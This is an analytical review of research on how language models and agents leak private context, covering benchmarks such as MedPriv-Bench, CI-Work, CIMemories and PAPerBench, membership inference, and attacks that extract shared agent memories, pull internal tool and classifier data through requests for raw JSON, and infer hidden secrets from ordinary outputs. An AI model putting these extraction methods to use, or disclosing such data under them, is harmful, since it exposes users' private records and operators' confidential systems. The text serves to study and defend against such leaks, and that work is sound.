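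On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PINE cut the reconstruction rate (the length of the recovered text relative to the original) from 88.88 to 58.03 percent. A written instruction not to repeat the context had almost no effect by itself, at 87.57 percent, and with both defenses the rate was still 52.34 percent. The comparison measured only copying, so it is unknown whether the defenses make ordinary answers worse. PINE's success is consistent with the position account but doesn't prove it, because PINE changes the attention between documents, which could make exact copying harder for reasons unrelated to position.

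### Reading more and writing more

Even when nobody asks for a copy of its context, a model answering a reasonable question may include private details simply because they are there. Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this in medicine in *MedPriv-Bench*. They added invented sensitive facts, such as homelessness or suicidal thoughts, to published case reports and wrote questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. An answer counted as a leak if it revealed at least one of the added facts.

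OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano leaked in 54.6 percent of cases when it was given the full context and told to protect privacy. To find the source of the leaks, the researchers varied how much the model read and how much it wrote. Retrieving three chunks instead of one raised leakage moderately and raised the usefulness of the answers from 4.30 to 4.88 out of 5. Limiting answers to 100 words while keeping the full context cut leakage to 14.8 percent, and usefulness fell only to 4.53. Limits of 300 and 500 words produced more leaks and slightly better answers than the 100-word limit.

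These leak rates come from an automatic classifier, which had trouble with long answers. In a sample that people also reviewed, GPT-5-nano's answers averaged 652 words, and the classifier found only 58 percent of the leaking answers that the reviewers identified. If it missed fewer leaks in short answers, the benefit of the 100-word limit was larger than measured. Three chunks is also little text by current standards, so the experiment can't rule out a stronger effect at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

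In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 125 simulated office tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to an outside partner. For each task, the agent searched emails, meeting records and other sources, then wrote a message to the recipient. It normally found four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't see. The researchers reported leakage, the share of sensitive items that the message disclosed, and violations, the share of messages that disclosed at least one.

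They varied the number of items of each kind from 1 to 12 and tested GPT-5. Leakage fell as the number grew, but violations rose steadily. Both can happen because each item can become less likely to leak while the chance of at least one leak increases. For example, 4 items that each leak 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, give a 34 percent chance of a leak, whereas 12 items at 6 percent give 52 percent. The larger collection is therefore safer for the person whose item it is, but riskier for the company sending the message, because any leaked item is a problem for the company.

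Making the items longer raised both leakage and violations. It also helped GPT-5 convey more of what the recipient needed, whereas adding more items made it convey less. A longer document offers more detail to use, but in these simulations it could also mix sensitive facts with relevant, harmless material that the model had to separate from them. With many short items, a model can leave some out entirely.

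The two studies suggest that how much a model writes, and how closely private facts are tied to useful ones, affect leakage more than the number of documents it reads. Neither study added irrelevant filler, so neither measures the effect of length alone. In Qi's experiments, too, longer contexts contained more text worth copying.

A limit on answer length is easy to add, but like any other rule, it is stronger when software enforces it. If software cuts off every answer at 100 words, an attacker who was getting 750 words per message would need at least seven times as many messages. This makes bulk copying slower and easier to notice, but it doesn't prevent the leak of a diagnosis or a password, which takes far fewer than 100 words.

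### Detecting a document without reading it

The presence of a document in a model's context can itself be a secret. If a clinic's assistant has a certain person's case notes in its context, that person is probably a patient there. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a copy of a document tries to find out whether the model has it too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attack against Long-Context Large Language Models*, assumed an attacker who can question the model but can't see its context. Their main methods give the model the first quarter of a document and ask it to continue, as in the usual test for memorised text. A model that has the document in its context can copy it, so its continuation will be much closer to the real text than a guess would be. One method counts the word sequences that the continuation shares with the rest of the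 document. The most elaborate method repeats the test with five split points and takes three measurements each time, including the probability the model assigned to its own words. It feeds the fifteen numbers to a small classifier trained on known examples.

The researchers tested LongChat-7B, an open model with a 32,000-token window, and always put the target in the middle of the other documents. Half of the candidates were present, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

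| Method | Accuracy, 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on fifteen measurements | 92.4% | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Word sequences in common with the true remainder | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.7% |
| Asking the model whether it has seen the document | 69.2% | 66.9% | 63.3% |

Asking the model directly whether a document is present works badly because it answers yes too often. The published figures imply that, with 30 documents, it answered yes for about 71 percent of absent documents. The completion methods performed almost as well when the number of documents tripled, so putting a document among others did little to hide it.

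These accuracies may overstate how well the attack works, because the absent documents came from a different dataset. A difference in style or subject could have made them harder to continue whether or not they were in the context. A stricter test would try each document twice, once with it in the context and once without.

### Saved memories in messages to other people

An assistant that saves facts about its user may also write messages to the user's landlord, bank or employer. Privacy researchers often judge what such messages should reveal by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting. Under this theory, a fact that belongs in a message to a doctor may not belong in one to a landlord.

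*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to ten invented people with an average of 147 recorded facts each. The researchers gave the model all of a person's facts as a block of saved memories and asked it to write messages for about 46 purposes. For a typical message, about 7 facts were necessary and 84 were clearly inappropriate. The researchers didn't count the remaining facts, which were ambiguous. In one blatant failure, the model gave a divorce case number to a benefits coordinator in human resources.

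The main measure counts a fact as leaked if the model ever reveals it in a message where it doesn't belong. For GPT-5, the share of leaked facts was 0.1 percent after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share reached 25.1 percent. This measure can't fall as tasks accumulate, so the increase alone doesn't show that the model became more likely to leak facts. Still, a low rate in a single message can add up to a substantial disclosure over months of use.

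The researchers call the model's behaviour arbitrary because identical requests exposed different facts, but chance seems to explain only part of the variation. If every fact had the same independent 9.6 percent risk in each round of tasks, five rounds would expose about 40 percent of them. The actual figure was 25.1 percent, which implies that some facts leak repeatedly while others stay relatively safe.

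Results for other models ranged from 14.8 percent for GPT-4o to 69.1 percent for Qwen-3 32B, also with five runs per task. GPT-4o disclosed less private information than GPT-5, but it also included fewer of the necessary facts (44 percent, compared with 57 percent). Stricter privacy instructions had a similar effect on GPT-5, which left out useful facts along with private ones. Larger Qwen-3 models did better, but the gains eventually levelled off. In CI-Work, by contrast, larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models miss sensitive details in long, untidy documents. CIMemories states each fact in its own sentence, so even a small model can find it.

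One of the CIMemories experiments comes closer to testing the effect of length. The researchers kept the necessary facts constant and gradually added facts that were inappropriate to share. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while the share of necessary facts it included stayed the same. But the added facts were all secrets, so the experiment doesn't show whether harmless memories would have had the same effect.

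Retrieving a few memories instead of supplying the full history may reduce the risk. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 cases in which a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining sessions. One session might give the date of an appointment, another the code of the programme it belongs to, and a third the meaning of that code. They then gave the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model an ordinary task that didn't require the combined fact. With the full history in its context, the model stated the whole fact in 22.9 percent of cases. With at most five items chosen by one of six memory systems, the rate was between 5.9 and 13.9 percent.

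Some of the protection came from losing information, since the system with the lowest rate supplied all the necessary details in only 60 percent of trials. But two other systems supplied them every time and still had rates of 11.1 and 13.9 percent, well below the full history's rate, so how a system words and connects its records seems to matter as well as what they contain. The histories were only four or five sessions long, so the advantage of retrieval here has little to do with very long inputs.

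Users can't easily check what an assistant has saved. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using accounts set up for invented people. On average, the memories displayed to the user contained about 20 percent fewer personal details than the researchers found to be stored. All five assistants still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted everything, so reciting a memory can inform a user who believed it was gone. In a proof of concept, Gemini disclosed memories to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9 percent.

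### One user's records in another user's session

Some agents save past requests and their solutions as examples. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar examples and imitates their solutions. If all users share one memory, those examples may contain another user's private information.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack on two such agents, both running on GPT-4o with 200 stored requests. One answers clinicians' questions about health records, and the other shops online. The attacker could only send messages, and asked for the retrieved examples instead of a solution. The request also had to suit the agent's abilities. The shopping agent can only search and click, so the attacker had to extract the text through one of those actions.

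With 30 messages, the attack recovered 50 of the stored medical requests and 26 of the shopping requests. The medical agent retrieved only 55 different records across those messages and the shopping agent 27, so the agents output nearly every record that entered their context. Retrieval limited the attack because different messages kept bringing up the same records. Messages designed to vary more in topic or length retrieved more of the memory.

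As the medical agent's memory grew from 50 to 500 requests, the number it leaked rose from 31 to 59, but the share fell from 62 to 12 percent. Retrieving more examples at a time also increased the total leaked, though the shopping agent had more difficulty reproducing the whole set once it retrieved four or more.

Giving each user a separate memory, which neither agent did, stops one customer from simply asking for another's records, but it doesn't protect against a malicious outside service that the agent uses as a tool. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) presents such an attack, in which the attacker's influence persists in the agent's memory across sessions. The attack recovered up to 80.0 percent of the stored records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0 percent with only 20 triggers.

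### A customer-service assistant that leaked everything except its prompt

A November 2026 security exercise shows how these weaknesses appear in a product. At a client's request, the French security company Quarkslab attacked the pre-launch test version of the client's customer-support assistant. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, reports more than two hundred attempts, none of which revealed the system prompt. The first 129 all asked the assistant to reveal something about itself, and all failed.

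The team then stopped asking for information and began specifying the format of the answer, requesting raw structured data of the kind programs exchange. The first attempt failed, but the second produced a leak. By repeating the method, the team obtained the layout of the system and its component agents, the tools and the inputs the assistant had given them, and the results of the safety classifier. It also obtained retrieved documents, including internal procedures written for support staff.

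El Yadini demonstrates the method on a laboratory copy, a fictional health insurer's assistant running on GPT-4.1-mini, because the client's system is confidential and its model unknown. The copy is simpler than the original, so it shows how the method works but not how often it would succeed on the original. The leak came from changing the form of the request, and the article doesn't link it to a long context.

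According to El Yadini, the safeguard failed because it was a rule in the system prompt, which led the assistant to judge the question rather than the answer. A customer's question about a claim looks innocent even when it asks for an unusual format. The problem becomes visible only in the reply, which the server in the laboratory copy passed to the user unchanged. El Yadini therefore calls output filtering the only reliable fix. A filter is a separate program that inspects each reply before the user sees it, so an attacker can't disable it just by persuading the model.

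Blocking this leak should be fairly easy. The operator knows the names of its tools and internal data fields and which documents it has just retrieved, so a filter can look for those names and for long passages copied from the documents. Paraphrase is harder to catch, because an answer that mentions a patient's homelessness in new words would pass a search for copied text. A filter that looks for meaning could catch it, and the MedPriv-Bench classifier gives an idea of how well that might work. It takes 0.056 seconds per answer and found 90.7 percent of the leaking answers on average across seven models. It also raised many false alarms, flagging 64 percent of the answers in the human-reviewed sample when the reviewers found leaks in 47 percent. It did worst on the longest answers, so a word limit on answers could make such a filter more reliable and give it less text to check.

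## The PAPerBench test of privacy from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens

PAPerBench is a large set of questions about long texts that contain invented personal data. In *Long Context, Less Focus* (February 2026), Gu used it to test language models on texts of 1,000 to 256,000 tokens and found that they answered less accurately as the texts grew. Gu presents this as evidence that long contexts increase privacy risk. However, for the privacy questions, the models had to count and classify personal data, not keep it secret.

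### How Gu built the texts

Gu started with about 2,000 short descriptions of imaginary people from a collection called PersonaHub. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, added made-up personal details to each description and expanded it into a longer account of the person's background and preferences. To lengthen a text further, the model wrote it in segments, basing each new one on up to the last 8,000 tokens of the previous one. Each segment added more personal data, and Gu recorded what was added. The data included account numbers, postal addresses, credit card numbers, email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and web addresses.

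Each text comes with twelve multiple-choice questions about privacy. Some ask how many items of one kind, such as phone numbers, appear. Others ask for the total number of sensitive items, or which kinds appear at least twice. A thirteenth question tests personalisation by asking which of five detailed requests best matches what the person wants.

Gu reports that the benchmark has about 29,000 texts and 377,000 questions, which is consistent with thirteen questions per text. But the figures for each length add up to only about 10,500 texts: 2,000 at each of five lengths up to 32,000 tokens, and 156 at each of 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000.

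Some texts also contain decoys, which are extra invented values in the same formats as the targets. Gu added them so that a model couldn't find the answer just by matching patterns. In one variant, the writing model received one target phone number and several decoy numbers, and had to include them all in the story without labelling any. One published sample question is how many phone numbers the text contains, and the correct answer is 1. If Gu asked that about a text with decoys, a model that counted every phone number correctly would have been marked wrong.

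### Scores up to 128,000 tokens

The table gives the percentage of privacy questions that the five largest models answered correctly. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20 percent.

| Model | 1K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.19 | 61.26 | 59.82 | 59.93 | 53.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.26 | 58.22 | 56.90 | 55.13 | 49.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.36 | 59.90 | 58.77 | 45.00 | 29.91 |
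| Llama-4-Scout-109B | 58.00 | 52.95 | 48.69 | 38.68 | 35.60 |
| Mistral-123B | 57.87 | 57.70 | 57.56 | 41.87 | 47.74 |

Even the best model got more than a third of the questions wrong at 1,000 tokens. Up to 32,000 tokens, every model except Llama 4 Scout lost less than four points. Most of the large drops came at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, where the benchmark has far fewer texts. Mistral's score partly recovered between those two lengths.

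Gu tested GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Scout on the same 1,812 questions at every length up to 128,000 tokens, so a change of questions can't explain the whole decline. GPT-5.2's correct answers fell from 1,145 to 975, a drop of about nine points. But at twelve questions per text, the set covers only about 151 texts, and a model that misreads a text may get several of its questions wrong. The standard error of each score is about 1.2 points if all the answers are independent, and about 4 points if the answers about each text are always right or wrong together. GPT-5.2's drop is probably real, but differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Both models' scores fell further at 256,000 tokens, though that test used only 348 questions.

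Some of the lowest scores seem to reflect a general breakdown in the model, so they are weak evidence of how it handles private data. Llama-3.3-70B has a window of 128,000 tokens, so the longest texts left it little or no room. Its personalisation score at that length was 8.39 percent, far worse than guessing. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B has a 32,000-token window and scored 8.33 percent on the privacy questions at that length.

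The task also changes with length, because each round of writing added more personal data, so longer texts generally had more items to count. Longer texts also had more items to count in the OOLONG-synth test that Sandlund used.

### Decoys, rare details and several kinds at once

Gu used Qwen3-235B to study other causes of error. Decoys lowered its accuracy at every length. It also did much worse when each kind of data appeared only once, which Gu takes as evidence that models struggle to find sparse private details. But that experiment included decoys, so some errors may come from the model counting numbers that the answer key excludes.

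The test of several kinds of data at once avoided this problem because it had no decoys. All the texts were 64,000 tokens long, and each kind of data was sparse. Qwen3-235B did moderately well when it had to establish that at least two kinds of data were present. When the minimum rose to three or four, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Since the length stayed the same, the extra errors must have come from having to combine more findings.

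### Why a wrong count is not a leak

A model that counts four phone numbers in a text containing five has made a mistake, but it hasn't disclosed any of them. Gu's terminology blurs this difference between error and disclosure. One table, labelled as a comparison of "privacy protection", gives the share of sensitive items that models correctly identified in passages of about 150 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B identified only 23 percent of the addresses, which doesn't mean that it disclosed the rest.

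Worse recognition could still lead to more disclosure. Let r be the chance that a model recognises an item as private, d₁ the chance that it discloses a recognised item, and d₀ the chance that it discloses an unrecognised one. The overall chance of disclosure is

r·d₁ + (1 − r)·d₀

If d₁ is 5 percent and d₀ is 15 percent, disclosure rises from 6 to 8 percent when recognition falls from 90 to 70 percent. But a model that fails to recognise an item because it overlooked the item is also unlikely to repeat it. In that case, d₀ could be lower than d₁, and worse recognition would mean fewer leaks.

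To find out which is true, an experimenter could ask a model to identify each private item in a set of texts and, separately, give the same model an ordinary task on the same texts in which it might disclose that item. Comparing the results item by item at each length would give both d₁ and d₀. Gu's records of the planted data would make such a test fairly easy to add.

A model can recognize protected information and still reveal it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports that 52 answers in 895 adversarial trials leaked a protected value. In 27 of those 52, the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

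There is also evidence that recognition can help. In *Doc-PP*, Jang, Chang and Lee (2026) gave models extracts from business reports and similar documents, banned them from disclosing one fact, and asked for a summary that would naturally include it. Gemini 3 Flash revealed the fact in 64.6 percent of its answers. The rate fell to 30.5 percent when the model had to split its draft into separate claims and check each against the ban. The answers also lost some permitted content, and coverage of the required points fell from 69.0 to 55.8 percent. This recognition is much more specific than counting, since the model is told which fact to withhold and looks for it in its own draft.

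### Deriving the attention-dilution theorem

Gu attributes the decline to attention dilution and offers a theorem to support this. Take a text of n tokens, of which m matter for the task. A token with score s has a weight of exp(s) before softmax divides by the total, so the relevant tokens' combined share of attention is

A = (sum of relevant weights) / (sum of relevant weights + sum of ordinary weights)

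Let μᵣ be the average weight of a relevant token and μₒ that of an ordinary one. In a long text, the law of large numbers makes the sum of the ordinary weights close to (n − m)μₒ. Using the average for the relevant tokens as well gives

A ≈ mμᵣ / (mμᵣ + (n − m)μₒ)

The top of the fraction stays the same as n grows, while the bottom grows in proportion to n. The share therefore falls towards zero at about the rate of 1/n, even if relevant tokens score much higher than ordinary ones. The result depends on several assumptions:

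- The number of relevant tokens stays fixed as the text grows.
- The scores are independent of one another. Relevant scores all come from one distribution and ordinary scores from another, and neither distribution changes with length.
- The average weights are finite, and the ordinary average is above zero.
- The calculation covers one attention head in one layer, and the token doing the attending can see the added text.

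The last assumption excludes tokens that come before the added text, because a model generating text can't use later tokens to process earlier ones. The assumption normally holds for a question at the end of a long document.

To link attention to wrong answers, Gu must also assume that the prediction depends on the text only through this head's output, and that a small change in that output has a limited effect on the prediction. Real models have many heads and layers, so a detail that one head misses may still affect the answer through another.

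The benchmark doesn't match the theorem's first assumption either, because Gu planted more data in longer texts. If relevant and ordinary tokens increased in the same proportion, the formula would predict no dilution.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier proof that needs fewer assumptions, in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They showed that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token's share of attention can exceed exp(δ)/n, where n is the number of tokens. They also proved that the score gap is limited in this way in any transformer with a fixed vocabulary. With ordinary softmax and fixed weights, attention must therefore eventually spread out as the context grows, but a large δ can postpone this well beyond the lengths people use.

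### A worked example

Suppose 10 tokens are relevant and each has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, their share is

10 × 1,000 / (10 × 1,000 + 990) = 91 percent

At 128,000 tokens, the 990 ordinary tokens have become 127,990, and the share is 10,000 / 137,990, or about 7 percent.

To restore the 91 percent, each relevant token's weight must grow about 129-fold, as much as the number of ordinary tokens did. Because weights are exponentials of scores, the score gap has to rise by only ln(129), or about 4.9, from 6.9 to 11.8.

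| Text length, tokens | Share if the gap stays at 6.9 | Gap needed for 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 6.9 |
| 16,000 | 38% | 9.7 |
| 128,000 | 7% | 11.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 13.8 |

Gaps of this size are possible in real models. Veličković and colleagues gave two small Gemma models a file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head. The average gaps were 5.69 and 5.82, smaller than the example's starting gap. The widest were 14.78 and 32.74, larger than the gap required in the example at a million tokens. The typical head in these models would lose focus in a long text, but a few could stay focused.

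Designers can also widen the gap automatically by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed this, and *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) added a learned multiplier. In the worked example, scaling by ln(128,000)/ln(1,000) would widen the gap from 6.9 to 11.8 and keep the share at 91 percent. The share holds steady because the relevant tokens' starting weight equals the starting length. With a smaller initial gap, the same scaling would slow dilution without stopping it.

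In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified model of attention, weak scaling makes all tokens increasingly alike, while excessive scaling makes each token attend only to itself. The transition occurs when the scaling factor is proportional to log n, a rate they note is already used in methods from Qwen and others. In tests from *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), logarithmic scaling helped models with almost every kind of position encoding find a passkey planted in long texts.

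However, scaling attention scores doesn't guarantee good results on PAPerBench. Llama 4 Scout scales them to cope better with long inputs, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), yet its PAPerBench score fell from 58.00 to 35.60. The adjustment may be too weak, or something other than dilution may cause many of the errors. The timing of the decline also doesn't fit the simplest version of the dilution theory well. With a fixed gap, the example loses more than half of its attention share between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, but GPT-5.2 lost only two points over that range and Qwen3-235B gained one. Measuring attention while a model answers the questions would test the theory more directly.

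### Effects on the secret and on the rule

Even when dilution occurs, it doesn't necessarily increase leakage, because the added text can draw the model's attention away from both a confidentiality rule and the secret it protects.

Whether a longer context favours disclosure or silence depends on how much attention weight the secret and the rule protecting it each receive. Suppose one attention head gives each token of a 10-token secret 100,000 times the ordinary weight because the user has asked for the secret by name. Another head gives each token of a 10-token rule only 1,000 times the ordinary weight. As the context grows from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, the secret's share of the first head's attention falls from 99.9 to 89 percent, while the rule's share of the second head's attention falls from 91 to 7 percent. The longer context therefore favours disclosure, but it would favour silence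 if the two weights were swapped.

Some evidence suggests that models follow some rules less reliably in long contexts. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that several models broke formatting prohibitions more often as the context grew but still included the items they had been told to include.

A model can break an instruction it can still state. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models in conversations of up to 12 turns. The models had to complete each task while following a standing instruction, such as a required format. Their average success rate fell only from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12. When a model failed, the researchers returned to the same point in the conversation and asked it to state the instruction, which it could do in 88.6 percent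 of failures. Making the instruction easier to find probably would not have been enough to prevent those failures.

### Tests that count disclosures

Nobody appears to have replicated PAPerBench or run it on newer models. A few other experiments vary the amount of context and measure disclosure directly.

Jang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a proper length test. They kept the banned fact and the question the same but varied how much of the report surrounded the relevant page, from 2 pages on each side to 25. The model disclosed the fact 64.2 percent of the time with the fewest pages and 62.3 percent with the most. Rates in between ranged from 60.1 to 69.9 percent, with no clear trend. Within that range of lengths, the extra text neither made the fact harder to find nor noticeably weakened the ban. The test covered only one model, which they don't name, and about fifty pages fill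 only a small part of a million-token window.

*PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) also found no reliable effect, but over much shorter distances. In 1,000 invented conversations, a user revealed a phone number, email address, Social Security number or credit card number. After up to six unrelated turns, the tester asked for it back in three ways. At least one request succeeded in 38.7 to 54.6 percent of conversations, depending on the model. The conversations averaged only about 479 tokens, so the study didn't test long contexts. The kind of data mattered far more than the number of turns, and a single privacy score would hide the differences between kinds. GPT-OSS-120B repeated email addresses 78 percent of the time and Social Security numbers 0.14 percent.

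*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) measured the disclosure of training data by three small, older models in conversations with document retrieval. Clearing the conversation history reduced disclosure by 72 to 79 percent. Keeping one previous turn brought it back to the level with the full history, or slightly higher. Disclosure did not keep rising as more turns were added, which suggests that length was not the cause.

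In agent-memory tests by Yang and colleagues, disclosure was higher with all six memory systems when the model received every stored memory instead of a retrieved few, by between 0.7 and 8.3 percentage points. For some systems, the full set also contained more of the facts needed to work out the secret, so length alone may not explain the increase. Length and content also changed together in CI-Work, where Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5's violations rose as they added both necessary and sensitive items. One experiment has tried to separate the two at much larger sizes, by placing a Social Security number in a personal agent's context of up to 256,000 tokens.

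## A Social Security number hidden in a personal agent's context

A personal agent that fills in tax forms may hold its user's Social Security number, the nine-digit number that identifies a person to the US government and many banks. The same agent may write emails to strangers. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) asked in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* whether recipients of its messages could work out such a number even though the agent refuses to reveal it.

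The study covered two kinds of attacker. A passive observer reads answers to ordinary requests and looks for statistical traces of the secret. An active attacker plants text in the agent's input so that the model sends out the secret in a disguised form. Only the active attack involved long contexts.

### The predicate inference game

The researchers describe both attacks as a game about a predicate, which is a yes-or-no question about the hidden context. "Do the saved memories mention a pregnancy?" is an example. The game has three steps:

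1. A challenger picks a model and a hidden context at random.
2. The attacker sends the model k prompts from an allowed set and reads the answers.
3. The attacker guesses yes or no, and wins if the guess is right.

The attacker prepares by querying the same model through its public interface. It writes some contexts for which the answer is yes and others for which it is no, then records how the model responds to each prompt. This gives an estimate of P(r | p, b), the probability of response r to prompt p when the true answer is b. During the game, the attacker calculates

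L(b) = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

for both values of b and picks the one with the larger result.

A single response may be very weak evidence. Suppose 30 percent of responses begin with a greeting when the answer is yes, and 20 percent when it is no. One greeting makes the odds of yes only 1.5 times higher. But if 30 of 100 responses begin with a greeting, the odds of yes are about 17 times higher.

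The same method works for secrets with more than two possible values. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a digit, for example, though the researchers instead trained programs to guess each digit directly.

### Numbers recovered from ordinary answers

In the passive experiments, eight commercial models each received a random number, one, two, four or eight digits long, in the system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it. The researchers first asked for the number directly, 160 times in all, and no model disclosed it. That is only 20 requests per model, so a model that disclosed the number 10 percent of the time would still have had a 12 percent chance of never disclosing it in this test.

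They then gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing random numbers or writing a recipe. For each model and secret length, they used 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers per secret and prompt. They trained decoders, most of them small language models, to guess the digits from the answers, and tested them on a held-out tenth of the data.

The best combination of prompt and decoder recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, the recovery rate for the whole number was 82 percent from Opus and 44 percent from Gemini. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41 percent of individual digits, from Gemini, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing detectable at four digits or more.

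Adaptive prompting recovered 82 percent of Opus's secrets, while fixed prompts recovered only 44 percent. In adaptive prompting, each new request uses the digits recovered so far, which splits a search among 10,000 numbers into four choices among ten. With Gemini, adaptive prompting recovered 23 percent of the secrets, fewer than fixed prompts did.

The perfect two-digit scores are less impressive because every number in the test had also appeared in the decoder's training data. An attacker could also train on all 100 two-digit values, but not on every possible value of a long secret. In a stricter test, the researchers placed other numbers of the same length beside the secret and used only secrets absent from training. In the simplest version of this test, decoders recovered 38 percent of two-digit secrets from Opus and 54 percent from Gemini. For four-digit secrets, the rates were 1.4 and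 2.3 percent, which is at least 140 times better than guessing but far below the headline figures. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the added numbers may not explain the whole gap.

Leakage was highest when prompts requested lists of numbers as long as the secret. Creative writing and short two-turn conversations leaked nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. However, the researchers also tested one-digit secrets with 178 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They deleted every digit from the answers, and a decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified Opus's secret 61 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, a decoder could identify the secret 41 percent of the time from just the length and similar basic statistics of the answers. The secret therefore affected more than the models' choice of numbers, though a one-digit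 secret has only ten possible values, all of which the decoder had seen.

*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports similar traces. The attacker asks harmless questions and uses a weaker stand-in model to infer the hidden context. With access only to the models' answers, the attack succeeded up to 80 percent of the time against models that process both images and text.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

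Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to suppression. A model with instructions to protect a number tends to avoid it, even in a list of random numbers where it would sometimes appear by chance. They define

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

P(secret) is the share of the model's correct-length numbers that match the secret. P(uniform) is the share that would match if the model chose uniformly at random from all possible values, which is 1 in 100 for a two-digit secret. The result is 1 if the model never outputs the secret and 0 if it outputs it at the chance rate.

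Suppose the secret is 42, and an observer asks 50 times for 20 random numbers from 00 to 99. If the model avoids 42 and chooses evenly among the other 99 values, each of those should appear about ten times in the 1,000 numbers. The chance that a particular value never appears is (98/99)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 26,000. If 42 is the only value missing, it is almost certainly the secret. A single list of 20 would reveal little, because about 81 of the other values would be missing too.

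Real models output some numbers more often than others even without a secret, so the decoder first has to learn each model's biases. Models also often suppress the secret only partially. Opus scored 0.63, which means it output the secret at 37 percent of the chance rate.

Gemini must also have changed how often it output numbers resembling the secret, because avoiding the exact secret can't explain all the results. The researchers recovered the first digit of Gemini's eight-digit secrets every time. If Gemini had avoided only one number out of 100 million, its lists would have started with that digit almost exactly as often as before.

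Tests with several numbers in the context support the idea that protecting a number causes the trace. Decoders recovered the protected number but did no better than chance on the other numbers. Opus output the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini never output it.

Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Among the three models that the researchers classed as leaky in this comparison, the correlation was only 0.50, because GPT-5.4 suppressed the secret more than Opus did but leaked less. The high overall figure therefore comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. The lower figure doesn't refute the explanation, since a rank correlation among three models without ties can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

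There is also evidence that something besides suppression contributes to the leak. A random two-digit number contains 6.64 bits of information, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. In a test of the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think, decoders left 2.91 bits of uncertainty about the number before the model was trained to follow instructions, and 1.37 bits after all of that training. The training increased the leak, but more than half of the information leaked before it began.

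The researchers also argue that more capable models leak more. They base this partly on a correlation between a model's chatbot ranking and how varied its digits are. They call this correlation fragile, and it loses statistical significance if either Opus or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is left out.

### When a stricter instruction helps the attacker

If models leak a number by avoiding it, a more forceful instruction to protect it could make the leak worse. To test this, Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder on answers given under their default instruction, then used it on answers given under other wordings of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of digits the decoder identified correctly for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10 percent.

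| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal confidentiality policy | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| Default instruction | 43 | 42 | 70 |
| One short sentence | 5 | 17 | 69 |
| Confidential file of personal notes | 4 | 8 | 66 |

Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked the most under the strictest wording. Scores under casual wordings may have been low partly because the decoder was trained on the wrong pattern, and retraining it might have raised them. But a mismatch can't easily explain why the long policy scored higher than the wording used in training. Each score comes from only ten secrets and a single run.

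No direct reply to the paper has appeared, but a separate study, *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it for lists of random even numbers. Their attacker has a copy of the model and knows the rest of the prompt. The attacker inserts each candidate PIN, calculates how probable the observed lists would have been, and picks the PIN that makes them most probable.

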